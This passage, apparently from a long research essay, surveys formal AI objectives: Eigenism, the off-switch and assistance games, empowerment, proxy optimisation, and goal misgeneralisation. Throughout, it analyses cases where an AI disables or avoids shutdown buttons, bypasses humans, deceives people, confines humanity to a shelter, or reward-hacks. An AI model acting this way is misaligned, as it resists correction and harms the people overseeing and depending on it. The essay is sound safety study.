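Suppose a billion people have wellbeing 10, a hundred trillion AIs with wellbeing 0.1 arrive, and g is 0.6. A utilitarian would welcome the AIs because they add 10 trillion units of wellbeing to the humans' 10 billion. Under Eigenism, their arrival lowers S from 10 to about 4.06. The members' distinctive part contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the generic part contributes about 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

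The result depends on the newcomers being worse off than the people already there. If the AIs had a wellbeing of 1,000, S would rise from 10 to about 604, because the limit in step 3 applies to the number of AIs, not to each one's wellbeing. Humans' distinctive part would still contribute only 4. If removing humans freed enough resources to raise the AIs' average wellbeing by more than 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7, S would be higher without humans.

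Hendrycks could answer that alien minds would share almost nothing with the community, so their happiness would hardly count. That is a reasonable defence against the utility monster in Chicago, but it works less well for AIs trained on human writing, which would share much of our language and culture. The derivation therefore rules out replacing humanity with a mass of barely happy AIs, but not with a mass of extremely happy ones.

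### Making a person redundant

Since carriers split each piece equally, a piece of the pattern contributes its size multiplied by the average wellbeing of its carriers. An AI can therefore raise S by changing who carries a piece, without helping anyone. Suppose the AI in the first example has wellbeing 10 and the person has 4. Their private history makes up a tenth of the pattern:

| Carriers of the private history | Average wellbeing | Contribution to S |
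|---|---|---|
| The AI and the person | 7 | 0.7 |
| The AI, the person and another AI with wellbeing 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| The AI alone, after the person's death | 10 | 1.0 |

The middle row repeats the third carrier. The bottom row applies Hendrycks's rule to losing a carrier instead of adding one. As long as the AI keeps its memories, the person's death passes the whole credit to the AI, and S rises. If the person fares better than the AI, their death lowers S. With a wellbeing of 20, for example, the person would raise the contribution to 1.5, and their death would lower it to 1.0. The formula therefore gives the AI a reason to keep this person alive if they fare better than it does, but to let them die if they fare worse.

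Some of Hendrycks's other ideas reduce the problem. He judges the harm of a death by comparing the whole future with and without it, so the AI would have to count the good years and new shared history the person might still have had. He also offers an optional version of the theory that gives extra protection to beings who carry something nobody could reconstruct. For a completely irreplaceable being, this version uses the logarithm of wellbeing, ln(w), instead of wellbeing w. If death counts as a wellbeing of zero, the logarithm falls to minus infinity, and no finite gain elsewhere can make up for the death.

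That protection disappears in the fuller version, which also covers suffering. Hendrycks uses ln(w + 1) in that version so that the curve passes smoothly through zero. A fall in wellbeing from 9 to 0 then lowers utility by ln(10), about 2.3, multiplied by the person's connectedness. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh that loss.

An AI could also reduce a person's irreplaceability. Hendrycks urges people to preserve their private writings, relationship histories and biological samples so that future generations might restore them. He means this as a safety net, not a substitute for living people. But a better archive makes the person less irreplaceable, which weakens the extra protection. A running copy that could fare well or badly would take a share of the credit itself, but an archive on a disk probably wouldn't, since Hendrycks gives an AI companion a connectedness of zero unless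 it is sentient.

A person's weight in S can fall without any action by the AI. The Substack post raises the question of whether a spouse with dementia would matter barely more than any other dementia patient. If the person in the example forgot the private history, they would no longer carry it, and their connectedness would fall from 0.05 to almost nothing just when they needed the most help. While its concern lasts, the AI cares about the person because their wellbeing is part of S, not because it depends on them, but how much it cares depends on what the person carries.

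### Redundant sufferers and average wellbeing

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* argues more broadly against the theory, using examples meant to challenge Eigenism as a moral truth. Hendrycks might reply that the formula could be a useful motive for an AI even if it were not true. The examples would still matter for safety, because a powerful AI that followed the formula would act on its implications.

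The most serious objections concern copies. Suppose an AI shares 2% of its pattern with Bob and nobody else, and Bob is being tortured, with a wellbeing of −100. The AI and Bob split the 2% equally, so Bob's share is 0.01 and he contributes −1 to the AI's utility. If someone creates a million identical Bobs and tortures them all, the Bobs together hold nearly all of the 2% and contribute about −2. A million victims count about twice as much as one, and further victims add almost nothing. According to the post, copies of someone in torment could even matter less than one unique person in mild discomfort, and if the universe is infinite and contains endless copies of us, nobody on Earth may matter at all.

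Related objections arise because the formula averages wellbeing. In a world where everyone has a wellbeing of −10, adding a huge population at −9 improves S, though every new life is miserable. With g at 0.6, the gain is close to 0.6 × (−9 + 10) = 0.6. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about *average utilitarianism*, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. S can also fall when everyone becomes better off and some happy people are added, if the newcomers are less happy than the rest. Killing people could be neutral under the formula if exact copies of them existed elsewhere.

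The post also argues that similarity is not a good reason to care about someone. If a stranger's child had a mind more like a parent's than the parent's own child did, then under Eigenism the parent should save the stranger's child. According to the post, people should help their families for their families' sake, not because their families are partly them. It also objects to the sizes of the weights, and puts the self's weight at 360 billion times a foreign stranger's. The estimates in the table above give a ratio of about 900 billion.

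Readers raised similar points in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter asked whether the theory would justify sexism, racism and nationalism, since people may be more connected to others like themselves. The commenter also noticed that the family dog gets about three quarters as much weight as all foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks's paper says that shared traits such as race give negligible reasons for concern, because so many people share them that each gets almost no credit. The Substack post argues in response that such traits should give no reason for concern.

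Hendrycks restated his position in the September 2026 AI Frontiers essay on utilitarianism. He presented Eigenism as a formal version of commonsense morality that balances wellbeing against a society's ability to preserve itself, and said it doesn't recommend replacing humans. He didn't answer the objections about copies and averages in the essay.

Hendrycks could answer that the penalty for redundancy is optional, since his paper says it belongs to the Shapley version and not to Eigenism as such. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* gives a reason to drop it: two systems might have the same self and still be separate beings that can each fare well or badly. If every carrier got full credit for what it holds, a million tortured Bobs would count a million times as much as one, but so would a million copies of an AI. Each copy would carry the AI's entire pattern, so its weight would be 1, while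 the person who shared the AI's private history would have at most 0.7, even after credit for all the generic knowledge. Keeping the penalty would not protect that person either. Leaving generic knowledge aside, a million copies would together hold about 0.4 of the pattern, and the person's connectedness would fall from 0.05 to about one ten-millionth, because the private history would have a million more carriers.

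## Objectives in which the AI's survival counts only as a means

Eigenism starts with an AI that cares about itself and tries to make people part of that self. A rival view is that the AI's utility function should contain only human interests, so that its own survival matters only as a means of serving them. By Omohundro's argument, such an AI would still have reasons to protect itself, but it would lose them whenever people were better off without it.

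### Assistance games

The best-known version of this view is the *assistance game*, which the computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, and only the human knows these. The robot starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences the human might have, and updates it by watching what the human does. Because they share the payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed in. In the turn-taking version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human's best action depends partly on what the robot believes. For example, a person might reach for the teapot early to show the robot that they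 want tea.

An objective that leaves out the AI's interests still needs weights for different people's preferences, because those preferences conflict. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that maximises the sum of many people's payoffs. Each person then has a reason to mislead the robot about what they want. In one version of the game, people show their preferences by making choices before the robot acts, so anyone who misleads it must first make a choice that is worse for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues explore how far this discourages deception.

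### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot with this kind of objective would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

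Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +2 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −3. The human knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +2 | −3 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The robot waits because the human will stop it only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. This depends on the human's choice carrying information about the action. If the switch were pressed at random, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and being off, so it could never exceed the higher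 of the two.

Real people sometimes choose wrongly. If the human does so 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.96, which is still better than acting. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 1.75 and waiting only about 1.70, so the robot bypasses the human. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

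They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (human's responsiveness) − |μ| × P(human overrides the robot's best guess)

Responsiveness is how much, on average, a small rise in the action's value increases the chance that the human allows it. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, so a robot that becomes surer of what people want has less reason to defer to them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available.

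### What a survival term costs

Now suppose the designer gives the AI a value s for staying on, in addition to the human's payoff. Acting at once always keeps it on, while waiting keeps it on only when the action is good:

- Act at once: 0 + s
- Wait: 0.6 × (2 + s) + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 + 0.6s

The AI bypasses the human once s exceeds 3. At s = 5, for example, acting scores 5 and waiting scores 4.2, so the AI acts and the human gets 0 on average instead of 1.2.

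The threshold is 3 because that is the harm the switch prevents. When the human presses it, the AI avoids a loss of 3 but gives up s. The threshold doesn't depend on the probability of harm, so it would still be 3 if the action had only a 1% chance of being bad. In effect, s is the amount of harm the AI will risk doing to people to stay on. An AI with s = 1 would wait for the human here, but it would bypass the human if the possible harm were 0.5. Human mistakes lower the threshold, because people will sometimes switch off an AI that is doing good. With a 10% error rate, it falls to about 2.3.

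The same conflict arises for any joint objective with a separate term for the AI's survival. The term gives the AI a reason to protect people it depends on, but also to resist them when they try to stop it. A small enough s might be acceptable, but the designer would have to compare it with human harms on a scale that utility theory does not provide. How small s must be would also depend on the least serious harm that people wanted to be able to stop.

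### When the AI is wrong about what people want

Setting s to zero doesn't guarantee that the AI will defer. The AI defers only if it takes a press of the switch as evidence that it is doing harm, and a single programming error can prevent this. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, so that the AI counts the −3 in the example as +3. The AI now believes the action is worth either 2 or 3, with an expected value of 2.4. If the human presses the switch, the AI can only conclude that the human has made a mistake.

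Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of games around such an error. ("CIRL" is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and an AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including shutdown.) The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the AI read the −50 as +54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says, so 5% of all games end in a loss of 50. This costs 2.5 on average, which is more than the human can gain from the rest, since no outcome is worth more than 2. Carey tried several ways of adding a shutdown button:

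| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI decides whether to obey the button | An AI with the error ignores it |
| Programmers hard-code obedience | The human can expect a payoff of 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, but the AI can avoid the button | An AI with the error avoids it |
| Large reward for shutting down | Even a correct AI shuts down, and the payoff is 0 |
| Reward for shutting down equals what the AI expected from continuing | Works if avoiding the button costs the AI a little, fails if it gains a little |

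The last design fails if, for instance, the AI can use the button's parts for something else. Carey mainly argues that a shutdown button exists for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should work as long as one small, checked piece of code is correct, even if parts of the AI's model of human preferences are wrong.

Deference can also fail without a programming error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the AI can learn about human preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide whether to act. Garber and colleagues (2025) studied games in which the human and the AI see different things, and found that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025). *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game AI will shut down when it should if four conditions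 hold:

1. It has worked out the human's values from what it has observed.
2. It is able to shut itself down.
3. The human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.
4. It knows everything the human has observed.

These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, but the last two would be hard to meet outside a simple game.

### Replies to the objection

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a wrong model can make a robot disobey when it shouldn't, but they don't think blind obedience is the answer. A car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. They prove that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model can do better by inferring what people want than by following every order.

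Their remedy for wrong models is to include more features than the robot seems to need. The robot scores each option on several features and learns from people's orders how much weight to give each feature. Suppose there are two features and three options, which score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle option the single best one, so if that option is shutting down, the robot can't find weights that justify the order. A third feature, such as danger, solves this if shutting down scores 0 on it and the other options score 1. A large negative weight on danger then makes shutting down the best option.

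In simulations with ten features, robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less often than they should have. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues suggest treating refusal of the first order as a warning sign. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain its orders should almost always obey the first one, so if it would refuse, it is probably missing a feature and should be more obedient. Carey replies that an AI able to detect only some kinds of error will remain incorrigible when it has errors of other kinds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as a debate over whether this behaviour is desirable or a flaw.

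Carey's criticism is stronger for shutdown orders than for ordinary ones. If a robot wrongly ignores an order to make coffee, its owner can repeat the order or replace the robot, but the owner may not be able to recover if it wrongly ignores a shutdown order. A designer could therefore let the AI use its judgement about most orders but hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, provided that someone competent controls the switch. The AI would still need a reason not to avoid the switch.

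*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the AI a small set of separate utilities, and proves that these guarantee corrigibility in a one-round off-switch game where the human and the AI see different things. Designers would have to specify these utilities correctly, but that may be easier than describing everything people care about. The researcher Paul Christiano's reply is more empirical. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents it, training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown may make corrigibility stable, even if the AI isn't reasoning as the off-switch game assumes.

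### Empowerment

An assistance-game AI has to learn what people want. It could instead protect their ability to get whatever they might want. *Empowerment* is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. In information theory it is the *channel capacity* from actions to later observations:

empowerment = max I(actions; later observations)

Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent that can reliably reach any of eight places it can tell apart has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. It has none if it is dead, or if it is trapped and every action leaves it in the same place.

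Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed giving a robot three such terms. They wanted to capture the spirit of the laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction without requiring the robot to understand words like "harm".

| Term | Influence it measures | Asimov's law |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Human's actions on what the human senses | First: protect humans |
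| Transfer empowerment | Human's actions on what the robot senses | Second: obey humans |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions on what the robot senses | Third: protect itself |

Salge and Polani illustrated each term with a simulated robot that shares a space with a person. In one scenario, a laser blocks the person's path but can't harm the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that the person can get past, and low when the robot stands close enough to get in the person's way. No one has told the robot what a laser is or where the person wants to go.

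In another scenario, a safety system shuts the robot down whenever it comes too close to the person. Inside that zone the robot's own empowerment is zero, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep its distance. Transfer empowerment is highest just outside the zone, where the person can stop the robot by taking a step, so the transfer term draws the robot towards where its own empowerment starts to fall. Salge and Polani point out that control over a shared variable, such as the robot's position, is a limited resource. The robot has no control over its position if the person controls it completely. The robot's empowerment term therefore creates the same conflict as s in the off-switch game.

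They also describe work by Guckelsberger and colleagues on a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. The player could shoot arrows, and the companion assumed that every player action was equally likely, so it avoided standing where the player might hit it. The researchers reduced this problem by having it assume that the player would never kill it. When two enemies threatened the companion and the player at once, the companion first escaped, then rescued the player, then dealt with its own attacker. The player lost a little health but kept a useful ally.

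The companion used a weighted sum of the terms, and Salge and Polani leave open what the weights should be. Ranking human empowerment first, as Asimov's laws suggest, would make the other terms irrelevant, as in the lexicographic rule for survival. It would also require a robot to let every robot on Earth be destroyed to save one person from a scratch. But Salge and Polani suspect that the other terms may not be needed. A robot that looked far enough ahead would predict that people would have fewer options without robots, so human empowerment alone would give it a reason to stay in working order and respond to people. This is a conjecture, and their simulated robots looked only a few steps ahead.

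*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It trains a coding assistant to write only code that is easy to predict, leaving the important design decisions to the programmer. The assistant doesn't try to infer the programmer's goal.

### Maximising human power alone

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, dropped the robot's terms and proposed an AI that maximises human power alone. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from a list of axioms. They define a person's power by how many possible goals the person could attain, and how reliably:

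power of one person = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining each goal)²

Chances count for less if attaining the goal takes longer. Squaring them rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The AI then combines everyone's power:

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

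The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. The full objective also takes the future into account and scores human power higher when it is steady and certain. As a precaution against flaws in the measure, the AI usually picks actions that score well but doesn't always pick the best one. It needs a model of how people would pursue each possible goal, but it doesn't try to find out which goals they have.

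In 2025 Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world. A locked door stood between a simulated human and the green square the human wanted to reach. The AI didn't know which square was the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result shows that an AI can help without knowing someone's goal, at least when almost any goal would require the same help.

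The other results come from analysing simple models. The AI avoids offering so many options that people choose badly, and it usually divides resources equally. If people give wrong orders 10% of the time, it may ask once for confirmation before obeying. It might also deceive people. In one model, two people do best overall if both cooperate, but each cooperates only if they expect the other not to. The AI makes each expect the other not to cooperate, so both do, and each has a 3/4 chance of success. With accurate beliefs, one would have been certain to succeed and the other would have had only a 1/3 chance.

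The protection for individuals depends on ξ. With ξ = 1, the value used in 2025, no gain to one other person can justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. But with three people who have two options each, the AI would take away one person's choice if this gave each of the others eight options. ξ would have to be about 33 to rule out such a trade no matter how many of the world's eight billion people gain.

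The total also rises when there are fewer people. It is about −0.58 for three people with two options each and 0 for two such people. The formula therefore protects people from death only if the dead still count in the sum as people without options, and it treats almost every birth as a loss. Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics to cause difficulties for large-scale uses of the approach, as it does for theories of welfare.

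### Power and self-preservation without a survival term

Even an AI that values only human power can end up with more power than people. Heitzig and Potham imagine an AI that opens boxes of switches, each controlling some part of the world. Suppose every box holds ten switches, but only four have labels a human can read. The AI hands over those four and moves on to the next box, because handing over the other six would take time and wouldn't help the human. After ten boxes, the human controls 40 switches and the AI controls 60. The AI has no use for its switches, but it would flip them if it had to in order to open the next box. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem when human power is growing too. But it does make people more vulnerable if the AI's objective or model of the world is wrong.

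The AI may also stop people from switching it off. In another model, the human's power is 100 when the AI is running and 90 when it isn't. A working pause button adds 1, because pausing the AI is one more thing the human can choose to do, but each pause lowers the human's power by 10 while it lasts. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the AI will disable the button if it expects to spend more than about one step in eleven paused. The AI accepts less pausing the more useful it thinks it is. If the human's power without the AI were only 50, the same formula gives a limit of about one step in a hundred.

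The AI is stricter about a button that would destroy it, because the loss would be permanent. With power of 100 and 90 and occasional pauses, it keeps that button working only if the chance of the human pressing it is below about one in a thousand per step. The AI gives its own survival no value, but it protects itself because it believes people need it. It would protect itself for the same reason if it overestimated its usefulness or was unknowingly reducing human power.

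Reducing people's dependence on the AI would help, since a pause would then harm them less. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if there were a small chance at every step that it would break down or turn against human power. This would give it a reason to make sure people could manage without it.

The model also assumes that the human presses the buttons with fixed probabilities, whether the AI is helping or doing harm. As with the lightning strike in the off-switch game, a press therefore gives the AI no reason to doubt itself. Heitzig and Potham propose a middle ground in which the AI starts by treating all goals alike and gradually learns which ones people have. If it also learned from people's use of the pause button, it could take a press as evidence that it was doing harm. But it would then need a sound model of human preferences, which their approach was meant to avoid.

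## When the human term in the objective is wrong

An AI can follow its objective exactly and still fail people if the term that stands for them measures the wrong thing. Giving that term more weight does not fix the problem, because the AI then puts more effort into whatever the term measures.

### Survival as the target

Suppose the human term is 1 if humanity survives the century and 0 if it dies out. An AI could leave eight billion people to run their own affairs, with a 99% chance that humanity survives. Or it could keep ten thousand of them in a guarded shelter and let the rest die, which would raise the chance to 99.9%. The AI chooses the shelter, because 0.999 is more than 0.99. Its objective doesn't count the other people's lives, or anything the ten thousand might have wanted to do outside.

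A designer could count living humans instead. This would rule out the small shelter, but the AI would then score highest by keeping as many people alive as it could, probably on the smallest rations they could survive on. The AI would still have a reason to confine people under either rule, because free people have accidents, start wars and might build a rival AI.

Rewarding welfare as well as safety might not fix this. Safety matters largely as a means to a good life, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how even a small reward for a means can displace the end. In its main example, an agent receives a large reward, M, for reaching the goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer also gives it M/20 for every step at an intermediate stage, an agent that maximises its average reward stays there. For instance, if each trip to the goal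 took 100 steps and brought no other reward, the agent would average only M/100 per step, a fifth of what it gets by staying at the intermediate stage. By analogy, an AI that received a small reward for every day people spent in safety might never let them out of the shelter.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that maximising a proxy depletes whatever it leaves out. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, such as health or freedom. People's utility rises with every attribute, but the designer can include only some of them in the robot's objective because people care about too many things to list.

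Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Formally, a function C(s) increases with every attribute, and the robot can reach a state s only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The theorem is that if the robot settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not yet have maximised it.

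Suppose an AI divides a budget of 12 units among people's safety, health and freedom. People's utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of any of them adds less than the one before. The proxy for this utility is the same sum without the freedom term.

| Stage | Safety | Health | Freedom | Proxy | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
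| Early | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Late | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| End | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the AI helps people, because they had too little safety and health. After the second row, it takes freedom that is worth more to them than what they get in return. Taking the last unit raises the proxy by 0.21 but leaves people worse off by 0.79. Yet even in the third row they are slightly better off than at the start, so a comparison with the starting point would not reveal the problem.

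Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated website that ranks posts. Its users and owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. Total utility eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two of the four the proxy included.

Adding a term for the AI's own good would not help. An AI could divide the budget between itself and people to maximise its own good plus b times the proxy. A larger b would then give people more safety and health, but freedom would get nothing at any value of b. An AI that bargains with people while caring about a proxy for their welfare has the same weakness, as does one that responds to a false reading of their distress.

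How much harm it does to omit attributes from the objective depends on how low those attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which people's utility eventually falls below any chosen level. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

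The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that real floors may not be so low. In the table, the floor for freedom is 0 and people's utility stops falling at 4.90. If they had started with one unit of each attribute, for a utility of 3, even this AI would have left them better off. The theorem also excludes every utility function that has a minimum, though maximising a proxy can do harm there too.

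Neth proposes a simpler condition. Maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every reachable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The example in the table meets this condition, because people start at 5.66 and can reach at most 4.90 without freedom. The condition is more likely to hold for people who already live fairly well than for people who are starving, so a crude objective might help a desperate population and still leave humanity as a whole worse off.

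### Listing everything with the wrong weights

A designer who managed to name every attribute could still get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose the AI's objective counts each unit of safety as 3 and each unit of health or freedom as 1. The AI then puts all 12 units into safety, and people's utility is √12, or about 3.46, which is lower than the 4.90 they got from a proxy that ignored freedom.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it trades one for the other, it might buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that for any outcome where one attribute can rise only if another falls, there is an objective that rewards every attribute and still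 ranks that outcome highest. If people would hate one such outcome, then some objective that includes everything they care about still ranks it highest.

This shows that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard an AI optimises. For example, a *quantiliser* chooses from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. In the restaurant, that would make the extreme menu less likely, but the AI would perform somewhat worse if the objective was right.

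### Freezing the omissions or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In one, the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain for people. In the table, however, the AI would have to keep freedom at 8, and the four units left for safety and health are already split evenly, which is the best split, so the AI would do neither harm nor good. It is also hard to make an AI leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

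In the other remedy, people revise the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, they name the attributes where an extra unit of resources would help them most. At the start these are safety and health, because an extra unit of either is worth about twice as much as an extra unit of freedom. The AI moves towards the second row, where an extra unit of any of the three is worth the same, and people stop it there. If it overshot to the third row, an extra unit of freedom would be worth more than twice as much as one of safety, and people would include freedom in the proxy.

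This remedy works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and if it lowers omitted attributes only when it needs the resources. Without the second assumption, the robot might wreck something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest course would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the remedies. If people name only the most and least valuable attributes at each step, and the robot leaves the rest unchanged, it eventually reaches the best state available.

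Neth replies that people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters at every step. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He considers a more modest rule, under which people let the AI run until things seem to be getting worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. This rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, but it requires people to know only whether life is getting better or worse. It also requires an AI that will let them stop it. As in the off-switch game, a term for the AI's own survival could therefore prevent people from correcting a mistake in the human term.

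### What counts as humanity

A designer could describe welfare perfectly and still leave it unclear whose welfare counts. According to AI Frontiers, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. A future in which people die out and happy AIs inherit the universe scores very well on x-risk but badly on hx-risk.

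If a joint objective protects intelligent life from Earth, the AI itself counts as part of what it must protect. The human term and the AI's own term then measure much the same thing. The two terms would stay tied together, but the AI could satisfy both by surviving after every human had died.

Some people would deliberately accept this. AI Frontiers quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying "succession to AI is inevitable". So AI builders already disagree about who humanity's heirs could be.

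Uploads are a harder case because philosophers disagree about whether a working software copy of a person's brain would be the same person, or conscious at all. An AI that maximised the number of living humans would benefit from counting uploads as human if they needed less energy than bodies. It might then benefit from editing them to need even less, and from counting a chatbot trained on someone's letters. Each step is small, but whatever meets the definition of a human using the least energy could end up very unlike a person.

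Testing the definition on many ordinary cases would not rule this out. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. Its objective matches people's values for three settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They also prove that in a continuous world, an objective can agree closely with people's values in any share of cases below 100% and still lead a powerful enough optimiser to the worst outcome.

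A designer could fix the definition of "human" before the AI became powerful, for example by counting only biological humans. This crude definition might one day exclude people who had chosen to upload themselves, but the AI would have no room to reinterpret it. Or the designer could leave new cases to human judgement. People would then need to decide who may judge, since otherwise the AI could create a million uploads and let them vote on whether uploads count. Even this more flexible option needs an initial list of people and a rule, outside the AI's control, for adding to it.

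### A right objective that training fails to instil

Developers do not write a utility function directly into a language model. They reward some of its outputs, and the model learns something that fits the rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which this goes wrong:

- **Goal misspecification.** The goal that developers give a model is a poor proxy for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.
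- **Goal misgeneralisation.** The model draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

The two errors can occur together. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that even a model that learned its training objective perfectly would go wrong if the objective did not match the developer's intention.

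*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reported a version of the coin result in a language model. The correct answer in the biased training set was always option A, so the reward was right every time. The model still learned to choose answers by position, and its written reasoning stopped matching the option it selected.

If an AI depends on people during training, it could be rewarded correctly for treating them well in every case and still learn to value only what they supply, rather than the people themselves. Training would also need cases where people need the AI's help but it no longer needs theirs, such as a town that still needs electricity after robots have replaced its technicians.

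*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a way to train for such cases without knowing in advance what they are. *Regret* is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, and the method trains the agent to keep its largest regret small. This directs training towards situations where the wrong goal does badly. The method depends on developers being able to train in those situations and reward the true goal reliably there. Developers could not safely create a world in which an AI no longer needed anyone, so they would have to simulate it, and a capable AI might notice that the world was simulated.

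A model might also learn to care about whatever gives out the rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, devised a test for this. They took versions of a model from different points in its training and used invented documents to teach each one what its grader liked and what another authority, such as users or the law, liked. They then tracked whom each version preferred to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not replicate the effect. This kind of training therefore does not seem to inevitably teach a model to please its grader.

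### A penalty that changed what a model disclosed

A penalty can also train the wrong behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

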